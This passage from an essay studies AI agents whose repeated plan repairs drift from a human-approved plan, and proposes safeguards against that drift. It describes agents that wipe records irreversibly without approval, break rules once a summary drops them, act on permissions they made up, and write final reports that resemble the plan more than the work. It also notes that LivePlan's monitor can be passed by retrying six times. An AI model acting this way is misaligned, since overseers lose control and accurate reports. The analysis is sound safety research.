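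Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer starts from projects that have no exact point of completion, such as writing a book. No single minute of writing is necessary to finish the book, and at many moments the author would rather read the newspaper, but someone who gave in every time would never finish. They conclude that a whole pattern of action can be irrational even if none of the actions in it is. Such a project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and it permits them at any particular moment to pass up the option that looks best in isolation. The self-torturer's project is a life without much pain, and it permits the wearer to refuse $10,000 even though one more setting would not feel more painful.

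This fits plan repair rather well, because it gives an agent grounds to stop and ask about a repair that is sensible on its own, and it explains why the same repair can deserve different treatment at different times. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a person offered a single turn of the dial, with no others before or after, may take the money and arguably must. By the same reasoning, replacing the nurse with a script might be fine on a weekend with no other failures, but it is harder to defend after three earlier repairs have weakened the plan.

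They illustrate the difference with an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets every earlier turn, blames the pain on an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. This person seems rational at every step and still ends in agony. An agent that checks each repair against only the current plan is in much the same position. Even if its disk holds a complete log of the earlier repairs, its designers have left that history out of the decision.

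The philosopher Michael Bratman defended sticking to the plan, arguing that a self-torturer who abandons the chosen stopping point can expect to go all the way to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop in time, since the last setting is plainly unacceptable. But they grant that someone whose only real options are to keep to the plan or go to the last setting should keep to the plan. I think that concession matters more for software than for people. Nothing in a repair-by-repair check would make an agent stop, so Bratman's prediction is a fair description of what the agent would do. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both solutions incomplete as accounts of human reasoning.

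A sceptic might say that there is no puzzle here. If the pain from a hundred turns of the dial outweighs the money they bring in, then the average turn is a bad trade, so at least some individual turns must be bad trades too. In a related reply, which Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy let the wearer try the settings many times and describe each one in words. The wearer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time. The settings therefore differ, and a careful person would eventually reach a turn that was not worth the money.

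Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of smoking. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the thousandth is as worth smoking as the first, and careful measurement will never identify a point at which to stop. Some repairs could be like this. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of destroying something irreplaceable, 20 repairs would carry a 33 per cent chance of at least one such loss, even though the last repair was no riskier than the first.

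Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* offers a way to accept that every advance is an improvement without concluding that the wearer should always advance. An option can be better than the alternative and still fail another condition it must meet. For the clinic's agent, such a condition might be that the manager's approval still covers the result. Some repairs would then need a decision from the manager even if every repair improved on a broken plan.

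### Safeguards that depend on each other

The self-torturer's steps are all alike, but the clinic's are not. Some of the damage came from the way two repairs combined.

When the agent cut the backup to two years of records, it relied on the old system to hold the older ones. When it later decided to wipe the old system, it relied on the backup. Each decision was defensible while the other safeguard was in place, but together they left the older records with no second copy.

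The agent thought it was safe to wipe the old system because a comparison of every record would run first and reveal any that had changed. It then replaced that comparison with a count. As with the nurse's check, no causal link recorded that anything depended on the full comparison.

A better check could have caught the first of these combinations without consulting the approved plan. Suppose someone had written down a requirement that every patient's old record exist somewhere outside the new system for 30 days. The two-year backup would pass this check, because the old system still held everything, but the wipe would then fail it. The wipe was a large step that looked small only because the agent measured size by counting actions.

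That is a real argument for spending effort on requirements instead of distances. But someone has to think of each requirement beforehand, and the manager had expressed this one only by listing two separate safeguards. The approved baseline still contains both safeguards, even if nobody wrote down why they were there, so comparing the revised plan with it would have shown that both were gone. A later section covers this kind of comparison.

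The order of the failures also determined which repair looked dangerous. Suppose the shortage of server space had appeared first. Wiping the old system would have been tolerable, because the plan still included a full backup. When the local disk later proved too small, cutting the backup to two years would have been the repair that put the older records at risk. The final plan is the same in both cases, but a person looking for the bad decision would pick a different one.

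### When every step passes and the whole fails

Organisations that use AI agents for routine decisions can have the same problem without any plan repair. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which each step follows the rule that applies to it but the whole process breaks the organisation's policy. Three of the paper's four authors work at a vendor, RunCtrl, and its proposed detector is untested. The cases are illustrations, mostly from insurance, so they show how such a failure can happen but not how often.

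In the most detailed example, an insurer requires a senior person to review any application with three or more material exceptions, which are significant departures from its guidelines. An application arrives with four. One software component finds that two listed locations are the same property, which leaves three. The next classifies an unclassified loss as a duplicate of an earlier claim, which leaves two. A third treats a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter, which leaves one. The routing step receives a count of one, correctly applies the threshold of three, and sends the application on without senior review.

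Kurady and colleagues call this *authority creep*. None of the components had permission to decide whether a senior person should see the application, but together they decided it. The researchers distinguish this from correcting errors. Deleting one copy of a record that a glitch stored twice involves no discretion, but deciding that a discrepancy doesn't matter is a judgement that could reasonably have gone the other way.

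The clinic's agent made that sort of judgement when it treated a local disk as an adequate replacement for an off-site store. If the manager had told it to ask after three significant changes, the agent would also have decided which changes were significant, and it could have reached Sunday night having counted only one.

No component in the insurance case is clearly at fault. Any one of the three adjustments alone would have left three exceptions and triggered the review. The count drops below the threshold at whichever adjustment runs second, which depends on scheduling. If the components ran in a different order, another component would be blamed, even though the evidence and the outcome would be the same.

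The other three types of violation differ in what goes unchecked.

*Threshold laundering* happens when a check comes too early. Suppose an insurer refers applicants with more than $250,000 of recent losses to one of its managers. The software calculates $210,000 and lets the application through. A late document then adds $75,000, but nothing checks the new total of $285,000. The manager's approval of the clinic's plan also came too early, because the plan was still changing.

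In a *cumulative sum violation*, no step checks the total. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. Similarly, if a plan limits each repair but not the whole chain, acceptable repairs can add up to a plan nobody approved.

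*Context collapse* is the closest match to a chain of repairs. An application contains five facts that matter to the decision. A series of programs summarises it, each working from the previous summary, and the human reviewer receives a file with only one of the five. Kurady and colleagues give the three summaries invented drift scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all small enough to pass. The final file is 0.19 from the original application, slightly less than their sum of 0.21, as the triangle inequality allows. The reviewer reads the file carefully and accepts an application that would have been referred on the full evidence.

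Each summary's checker can compare it only with the previous summary. Kurady and colleagues argue that making such a checker more accurate cannot help, because the information it needs is no longer there. This is true almost by definition, because they define a step-level check as one that uses only the state at that step. Still, it rules out the tempting remedy of having a more capable model examine each of the clinic's repairs for longer. If that model saw only the current plan, it could not discover that the nurse had once been part of the plan.

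They also consider moving the check to the end. This works for one running total but is harder when a process has several totals that settle at different times. In the clinic's case, a final check would also come too late, because the agent would already have wiped the old system.

Other researchers have described the same pattern. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats it as a new form of a long-known result in computer security, that individually secure parts may not be secure in combination. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that moves several patients' discharges earlier. Each change has a good reason, but together the discharges break the observation period required by the care rules. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran agents on simulated office and technical tasks. The share of runs ending in a violation ranged from 3 to 100 per cent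 by type of task, although the labels could not show whether an agent had removed private details before sending an email.

Moral philosophy has an older version of this question about blame. The New Statesman (2025) retells Derek Parfit's story of a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, yet no torturer has made any one victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit proposed judging what the torturers do together.

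An engineer who went through the clinic's log on Monday would find six repairs and six passed checks. A rule against wiping old systems would have saved this clinic's records, but it would not have brought back the nurse's check or the full comparison. At another clinic, the agent could keep the old system for 30 days and still lose a patient's allergy warning because nobody had looked for it in time.

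## What experiments show when AI agents revise their work many times

No published experiment seems to have tested the clinic's problem directly, by giving an agent an approved plan, breaking it several times in a row, letting the agent repair it each time, and comparing every version with the approved plan. In the travel experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the agents revised each itinerary only once. Tewari models repeated disruptions mathematically. In the model, each repair adds to a "patch debt" that makes later changes harder, until starting again is easier than another repair. Tewari checked this numerically but did not measure how fast such a debt grows in a working agent.

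*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) comes close to testing a single step in a series of repairs. Agents wrote a plan for a task on a website, explored the site and then revised the plan. For plans in ordinary language, perfect matches with a human reference plan fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent after the revision. Yet the revised plans worked better, in that the agents completed more of their subgoals. Nobody had approved the first plans, and the agents were free to rewrite them completely, so the result is better evidence about replanning than about repair.

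*PlanBench-XL* (2026) covers longer tasks, in which agents choose among many tools. Most failures began after the agent had made some progress. It then took a step that lay on no path to a solution, and rarely returned to one. This pattern accounted for 72.4 per cent of the GPT-5.4 model's failures. However, the benchmark measures departure from every working solution, and an agent can leave an approved plan and still reach a working solution, as the clinic's agent did when it reopened bookings on time.

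The other available experiments test parts of the problem. Some show what happens when an agent keeps building on its own output, including its mistakes. Others show what happens when the original instruction disappears from the agent's working history, or stays there but loses its influence. Researchers call several of these effects "drift", but few of them involve a plan and none involves a person approving one.

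### Edits that should cancel out

Measuring how errors build up over a long series of edits is hard because somebody has to know what the document should look like after each one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by using edits that can be undone. In one case, a language model splits a charity's account book into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, the model then merges the files back into one book in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference from it is damage the model caused.

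The researchers chained ten of these pairs into 20 edits. After the first edit, the model worked from the result of the previous one and never saw the original again. They ran 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which contains 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

For each field, they wrote a program that scores how much of the original content is still correct. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but changing "200 g" to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower it at all. Plan distance would be the same for both changes.

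The last column of this table gives the calculated score that each model would have reached after 20 edits if every pair of edits had preserved the same share of the document as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | 20 edits at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
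| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

All five models lost content, but more slowly than a constant rate of loss would predict. In a longer run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 kept losing content at a slowing rate and fell to 58.7, whereas a constant rate would have left about 5.

A likely reason is that the averages mix robust documents with fragile ones. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10 per cent in each pair of edits. The average falls from 100 to 95 after the first pair. At a constant rate it would reach 60 after ten pairs, but it falls only to 67 because the robust half stays at 100. The detailed results fit this explanation. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored at least 98 in 11 of the 52 fields, and nearly all the models could edit Python code without loss.

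Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. If plan repair behaves the same way, a developer who tests an agent on one or two repairs will learn little about how it handles 20 over a weekend.

Laban and colleagues also looked at individual runs and found that about 80 per cent of the loss came from large failures in single rounds, rather than from many small errors. Models would reproduce a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Stronger models had these failures later and less often.

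A per-repair limit could catch sudden large losses like these. But DELEGATE-52 is not a good simulation of the clinic, where the agent made six changes of similar size, all intentional. In DELEGATE-52, each pair of edits had a correct outcome that the models failed to produce. The benchmark therefore measures mistakes in carrying out instructions, and an agent that never made such mistakes could still reach an unapproved plan through its repairs.

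The risk that a repair will damage parts of the plan it should leave alone does carry over. An agent that rewrites the whole plan to change the backup step might also turn "30 days" into "3 days" further down, and the plan would still have ten lines. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the best models mostly kept the content but made it wrong.

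The clinic's plan is very short, which helps. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 still scored 91.4 after 20 edits, compared with 59.9 for documents of about 10,000. When it was given basic tools for editing files and running code, its score on the main test fell from 71.5 to 68.3, though the researchers note that theirs was not an optimised agent. A designer could probably avoid much of the risk by storing the plan as a list and letting the agent change only one entry at a time, while ordinary software copies the rest.

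The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and there seem to be no results for later ones. Later models would probably score higher, since GPT 4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7 after 20 edits.

A constant chance of error at each step fits some other tasks better. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly older models synthetic tasks, such as tracking several account balances through a series of operations. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell roughly as if each step had the same chance of going wrong. Mittal counted a run as a success only if the final answer was right, so one bad step could ruin it, whereas Laban and colleagues gave credit for whatever survived. A plan can survive some bad steps and be ruined by others. The clinic could have lost its off-site backup and had an uneventful weekend, but once the agent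 had wiped the old system, no later step could restore it.

### Building on earlier work

When an agent's task keeps changing, the agent cannot just try to restore its first version. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In each problem, a coding agent wrote a program and then extended it in stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and then three more languages. At each stage the agent received the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation that had produced that code.

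No agent solved every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. This figure is low partly because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the repeated tests, it passed 28.1 per cent of stages.

The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branching paths, which are hard to change safely. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By then it handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one shared routine.

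Code maintained by people also erodes, but less. In a comparison set of 473 human-maintained Python projects, erosion rose in 53 per cent, and it typically grew about a fifth as fast per step as in the agents' code. The comparison of speeds is rough because a step in those projects was one saved change, which may be much smaller than a stage of SlopCodeBench.

This is the nearest thing to evidence for Tewari's patch debt. The agents usually added to the existing code, which became harder to work with. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, though some of that increase would occur even with perfect code, because the programs also had more to do.

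Orlanski and colleagues instructed agents to avoid wordy and over-complicated code. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. But across the models tested, the instructions lowered the starting level and did little to slow the growth from stage to stage. Only GPT 5.4 ended with better code than it began with. An instruction to keep a plan close to the approved one might likewise help at the start without changing what happens at the tenth repair, but nobody has tested this.

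SlopCodeBench shows that an agent can handle each new request in turn and still end up with a program that nobody would have designed from the start. It doesn't measure how far a program has moved from what its user approved, because the user asked for every change.

### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1 by measuring, at each turn of a conversation, how much each model's probabilities for the next words differed from GPT-4.1's.

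In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user pressed it to be chattier and add a personal story. In another, the models played customers talking to a simulated shop or airline. The models' difference from GPT-4.1 rose and fell but did not keep growing. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6 to 12 per cent and raised an AI judge's ratings of their answers by 16 to 27 per cent.

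The researchers describe this as an equilibrium. If D is the difference at one turn, they model the average change by the next turn as:

change = a + b × D

When b is negative, the difference D tends to shrink if it is above −a/b and grow if it is below. For the Llama 3.1 70B model on the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so this level was about 14.8.

The value of b deserves more attention than the researchers give it. Adding D to both sides gives the difference at the next turn, a + (1 + b) × D. When b is close to −1, the last term almost disappears, so the next difference barely depends on the present one. Very little error had accumulated, so the model was hardly being pulled back from it. It wrote a new answer each time, with the original constraints still in its instructions.

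Plan repair lacks that fresh start, because each repair begins with the plan that the last one produced. A check that has been lost stays missing unless something restores it. The conversations were also short, at about eight to ten turns, and reminders did not always help. For Llama 3.1 70B on the rewriting task, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 when the researchers added reminders.

Still, the contrast with DELEGATE-52 suggests that access to the original may matter. Errors accumulated when models worked from their latest version and could not see the original, but not when they could still see the original instruction. This comparison cannot establish the cause because the models, tasks and measures all differ. Experiments that remove only the instruction from an agent's history provide better evidence.

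### Rules lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually produces more than that. Many agents therefore use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier working history with a shorter summary. The agent then continues without whatever the summary left out.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, describes an office assistant whose rules forbid it to email anyone outside the company. Early in the session, a user asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. It then works on other tasks for a while, and compaction shortens its history to a summary that records the state of the work but leaves out the rule. When the user repeats the request, the assistant sends the contract.

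To find out how often this happens, Chen wrote nine tasks, each with one rule, a long stretch of harmless work and then a request to break the rule. Seven models attempted them. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one ordinary compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that were never given the rule did what it forbade in 47 per cent of runs.

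Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. Three AI judges reread 81 of the compacted histories and voted on whether each still contained the rule. None of the agents broke the rule in the 18 histories that still contained it, compared with 40 per cent in the 63 that did not. A further test on GLM-5.1 isolates the cause more clearly, because only the rule's presence in the summary changed. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back.

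A capable agent could not make up for a bad summary. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from summaries written by the DeepSeek model.

Compaction had the largest effect on those company-specific rules, such as spending limits and which region to use for new software. Violations of them rose by 50 percentage points. For general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database, the increase was 6 points, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. Most of what the clinic's manager cared about belongs with the company-specific rules, because nothing in a model's training would make it require a nurse to look at 200 records.

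Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds. An agent working through a weekend of failures could easily go through several rounds, with each summary based on the one before.

In Chen's remedy, software keeps the exact wording of the rule and reinserts it after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. Violations returned to 0 per cent in all seven models. The agents still completed 99 per cent of a set of permitted tasks, so the reminder did not make them refuse everything.

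The 30 per cent figure depends on how tightly the software compresses the history, and Chen deliberately set a strict word limit. In a separate test, shortening the summaries from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88 to 23 per cent and raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. A developer with room for long summaries should lose fewer rules.

These results are good evidence that an agent can stop following an instruction because a summary has dropped it, and an approved plan faces the same risk. If the summary contains only the current plan, the agent has nothing else to compare a repair with, which is a reason to store the approved baseline outside the summary. But each of Chen's tests ended with a request that plainly broke a rule. The clinic's manager approved ten actions without saying which ones the agent might replace, so an agent with the whole list would still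 have to decide whether a spare disk was good enough. Reinserting the plan would let the agent notice drift, but Chen did not test how often an agent would then act on it.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent that normally keeps a stored record of what it has committed to do. When the researchers removed that record and changed nothing else, the agent abandoned its own plan at almost every step. This shows that the record kept this agent on its plan. But the agent never completed its task in these experiments, so they don't show that a record would have the same effect on an agent that can complete its task.

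### Permissions nobody gave

A summary can also add false information. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions and restrictions that agents had made up while summarising their own work for the next stage. The tasks were synthetic and involved keeping records, publishing reports and changing code. Each task had a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to do, so Chu could check the summaries against it.

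In one example, Ben Mehta approves renaming a folder and later withdraws the approval, but the agent's summary still lists Mehta's approval, subject to a condition. Chu restarted the task from that summary four times, and the agent renamed the folder in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent never renamed the folder.

Invented permissions and restrictions were uncommon in new runs with two small open models. An invented permission appeared in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of the other's, and an invented restriction appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent, respectively. Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, so the true rates are at least this high if their judgements are right.

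It is less clear whether invented restrictions change what an agent does. Chu's main test, fixed in advance, was whether the next agent asks for confirmation less often when the false restriction is removed. The agent asked 126 times in 148 runs with the restriction and 119 times in 148 runs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new tasks found an effect (p = 0.027), but it disappears if either of two task templates is left out, and Chu does not count it as a replication.

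Invented permissions matter more for plan repair, and the evidence on them is somewhat stronger. Removing them cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu decided to combine those runs after seeing the first results, and the drop was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11.

An agent at the clinic that read the false note "manager has approved local backup" in its own records would have no reason to ask again. It might treat the repaired plan as the new approved baseline, which would reset its distance from the approved plan to 0 without any decision by the manager. One false sentence could therefore do more harm than several small repairs. Chu did not test plans or chains of repairs, and the results come from small models. Larger models can have similar problems, since Chu cites an OpenAI report of a model that followed restrictions its predecessor had invented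 in a summary during training.

Changing one sentence in the agents' instructions prevented most invented restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On tasks not used to develop the change, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence works only where someone has written down every requirement, which the clinic's manager had not done.

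### Keeping the goal, inheriting the drift

An agent can also begin to neglect an instruction that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. For example, an agent told to maximise profit received emails and news articles over 30 simulated quarters that urged it to care about carbon emissions but never directly told it to change its goal. The researchers compared its investments with those of an agent under no pressure.

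All four models tested drifted from their goal to some degree. Telling the agent more firmly that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models showed no drift over 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model included for comparison, drifted under the pressure.

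The researchers then made one change, having the newer models take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting generally recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

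In a harder version of the experiment, the agents had to pursue low emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for those 32 quarters and the first ten after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put each quarter's new money into profitable shares, as instructed, but did not sell the low-emission shares GPT-4o-mini had bought.

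A repair program that keeps as much of the current plan as possible does much the same. Suppose a stronger agent takes over the clinic's move on Saturday evening, after a script has replaced the nurse's check. It might handle every later failure well without ever checking whether the script should be there. The comparison is limited because a plan differs from a share portfolio and Menon and colleagues gave their agents only two goals to choose between. Their takeover test without a change of goal also used only one drifted history, and another might have produced a different result.

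The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths in the queue pushed them to treat the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than running a fund and leaves less room for confusion. They also note that the runs differed in length and that models may favour one goal over the other.

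Together with Chen's results, these experiments suggest that keeping the original instruction in view may be necessary but not enough. Chen's agents obeyed a rule whenever they could see it, but they had no record of breaking it before then. Menon and colleagues' agents could see their goal throughout, but they also saw a long record of someone acting against it. A chain of repairs leaves a similar record. By Sunday night, the clinic agent's history is full of safeguards that it replaced without anyone objecting.

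### What the agent reports at the end

The manager's last chance to notice that the work has drifted from the approved plan is the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real sessions in which software developers used coding agents. It compared the agent's final report with the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically.

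On average, a report covered about one in eleven actions. This is not a fault in itself, since a summary has to leave things out. But the share was no higher in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, so a short report is a poor warning sign.

In 2,327 sessions, the researchers could also compare the report with a plan the agent had stated along the way. Like Patrón and Birch, they accounted for the order of steps when measuring how far the agent had departed from this plan. Most reports resembled the work at least as much as the plan. But the further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan.

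The study does not show that agents set out to hide changes. The researchers sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands, so a report could match the plan on this measure and still describe a particular change accurately. The plans were also the agents' own statements of what they would do next, and developers had not necessarily approved them. Even so, the tendency makes drift harder to catch for anyone who relies on the final report. At the clinic, the agent could report that it had backed up the records, checked the sample, compared the two systems and reopened bookings. That report would match the approved plan closely, and the agent could defend every phrase in it.

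## Comparing each repair with the plan first approved

The clinic's agent compared each repair only with the plan it was already following, and the manager learned the outcome from the agent's own report. Neither step used an unchanged copy of the approved plan. The obvious defence is to keep such a copy and check every repair against it before the repair takes effect.

### Storing the baseline

When the manager clicks Approve, software outside the agent stores the ten actions, the reason for each, and the constraints that any version of the plan must meet. The agent can read this record but can't change it. If the agent kept the record in its own notes instead, it could lose the record in a summary, as Chen's agents lost their rules, or add a permission that nobody gave, as some of Chu's agents did.

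Each proposed repair then has to pass three checks:

1. The repaired plan must still succeed from the present state and meet the stored constraints.
2. Its distance from the current plan must not exceed the per-repair limit.
3. Its distance from the approved baseline must not exceed a separate baseline limit.

If a repair fails the first check, the agent looks for another one. If it exceeds either limit, the agent stops and the manager decides. Otherwise the agent carries on.

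Suppose the clinic sets a per-repair limit of 2 and a baseline limit of 6. The first four repairs go through and bring the distance from the baseline to exactly 6. The fifth, wiping the old system, would raise it to 8, so the agent has to ask the manager first. The old system is still running and holds every record. The manager sees four approved actions that the plan no longer contains, each with its reason, instead of a single changed line. A manager who reads that the off-site backup and the 30 days of access both existed to preserve a second copy has a fair chance of noticing that both are gone.

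The limit of 6 is somewhat arbitrary. A limit of 4 would have stopped the agent when it replaced the nurse. A limit of 8 would have stopped it on Sunday evening, shortly before the wipe, and a limit of 10 would never have stopped it.

Unlike a per-repair limit, the baseline limit caps the plan's distance from the baseline however many repairs the agent makes. The per-repair limit is still worth keeping because, by the triangle inequality, two plans that are each 6 from the baseline can be as much as 12 from each other. With only a baseline limit, the agent could undo three replacements and make three different ones in a single repair without asking anyone.

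### Comparing with an outline

The software could test whether the repaired plan still carries out an outline the manager approved, instead of counting actions. The clinic's outline might be to secure the old records outside the building, convert them, have a person check a sample, load the new system, verify every record, keep the option of returning to the old system for 30 days, and reopen. The agent may change any number of actions as long as every item still gets done in order.

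Hierarchical repair already works partly like this. Under Zaidins and colleagues' definitions of SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, the tasks at the top of the tree stay in place through any number of repairs, even if every remaining action below them changes.

An outline test can be much stricter than a distance limit. It would stop the clinic's agent on Saturday morning, because a disk in the building does not put the records outside the building. It would also catch a repair that moved the nurse's check to after the load, even though that repair has a plan distance of 0. But the result depends on what counts as doing each task. If the library includes a method that uses a script to check a sample, the script passes. An agent built on a language model may have no library, so another model would have to judge whether a new step still does the task, and that model could be wrong.

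Coding agents are a simple case because they can follow the same outline for every task. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested a program called LivePlan on agents that fix reported bugs. Each agent's instructions are to find the bug, reproduce it, write a patch and validate the patch. Before each action, LivePlan checks the sequence of steps so far against fixed rules, without using a language model. If the agent tries to submit a patch it hasn't validated, LivePlan blocks the action and sends advice. It also blocks an agent that is stuck in a loop. If the agent just spends a long time in one phase, LivePlan sends advice but lets it continue.

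The researchers ran three models on the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs and other issues from large software projects. The share of problems solved rose from 21.8 to 34.1 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.2 to 28.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three, gained the least, rising from 52.5 to 58.0 per cent.

These gains come from advice as well as checking. When LivePlan finds a problem, it can get advice from a second, stronger model on what the agent should do next. When standard messages replaced that model's advice, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 25.0 per cent. The standard messages also contain advice, so none of the tests measures the effect of blocking alone.

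SAGE, a rival method, has the stronger model read a finished attempt and write a whole new plan for a second try. With DeepSeek-V3, SAGE solved 19 problems that the unaided agent had failed but lost 26 that it had solved. LivePlan, which makes small corrections towards a fixed outline, did better, gaining 33 and losing 2. Some of SAGE's plans contained confident mistakes, such as telling the agent to edit a file that didn't exist, and the weaker model followed them.

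With LivePlan, the share of runs on SWE-bench Pro that ended with a problem serious enough to block fell from 55.6 to 34.4 per cent. It did not fall further partly because LivePlan lets an action through after five blocks in a row, so that the agent doesn't get stuck. That rule is reasonable for a patch that somebody can still reject, but it would be a poor one for wiping a clinic's old system, because an agent could get past the check by trying six times.

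Liu and colleagues also did not measure chains of repairs. Their outline came from the agent's developers and was the same for every bug, so their results provide little evidence about how well an agent keeps to a plan that a person approved for a particular job.

### Forced and avoidable distance

Some distance from the baseline is nobody's fault. If the clinic's server has no room to run both systems, no repair can keep the old one running on it for 30 days. To separate this kind of change from the rest, the software can look for the plan closest to P0 among all the plans that would work now. Yuan and colleagues define the ideal revision of an itinerary in this way:

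P* = the valid plan X with the smallest d(P0, X)

In a chain of repairs, the designer has to decide whether the approved baseline or the current plan goes into the formula. With P0 there, it gives two useful quantities:

forced distance = d(P0, P*)

avoidable distance = d(P0, Pt) − d(P0, P*)

In the single-disruption travel cases, events forced one edit, so about 5.8 of the replanner's average of 6.8 edits were avoidable.

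Suppose that by the time the clinic's server problem appears, the off-site connection is back and the nurse has recovered enough to come in that evening. The test copy still doesn't have enough space for all the records. The table compares the agent's fifth repair with the workable plan that is now closest to the baseline.

| Approved action | Possible now? | Distance after the fifth repair | Distance in the closest valid plan |
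|---|---|---|---|
| Full off-site backup | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Load all records into the test copy | No | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse's check of 200 records | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Keep the old system for 30 days | No | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 6 |

Restoring an approved action reduces its share of the distance to 1, not 0, because the two-year backup and the script have already run and finished actions stay in the plan. Events therefore forced a distance of 6. The other 2 is avoidable and comes from the missing off-site backup and nurse, two of the safeguards the manager cared about most.

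An agent that stays close to its current plan is unlikely to find this better option. Replacing the 30 days of access with a wipe changes the current plan by 2. The plan closest to the baseline makes the same replacement and also brings back the backup and the nurse, so it changes the current plan by 4. A per-repair limit of 2 would send the larger repair to the manager, even though its result is closer to what the manager approved. A designer could avoid this by not counting changes that only restore approved actions.

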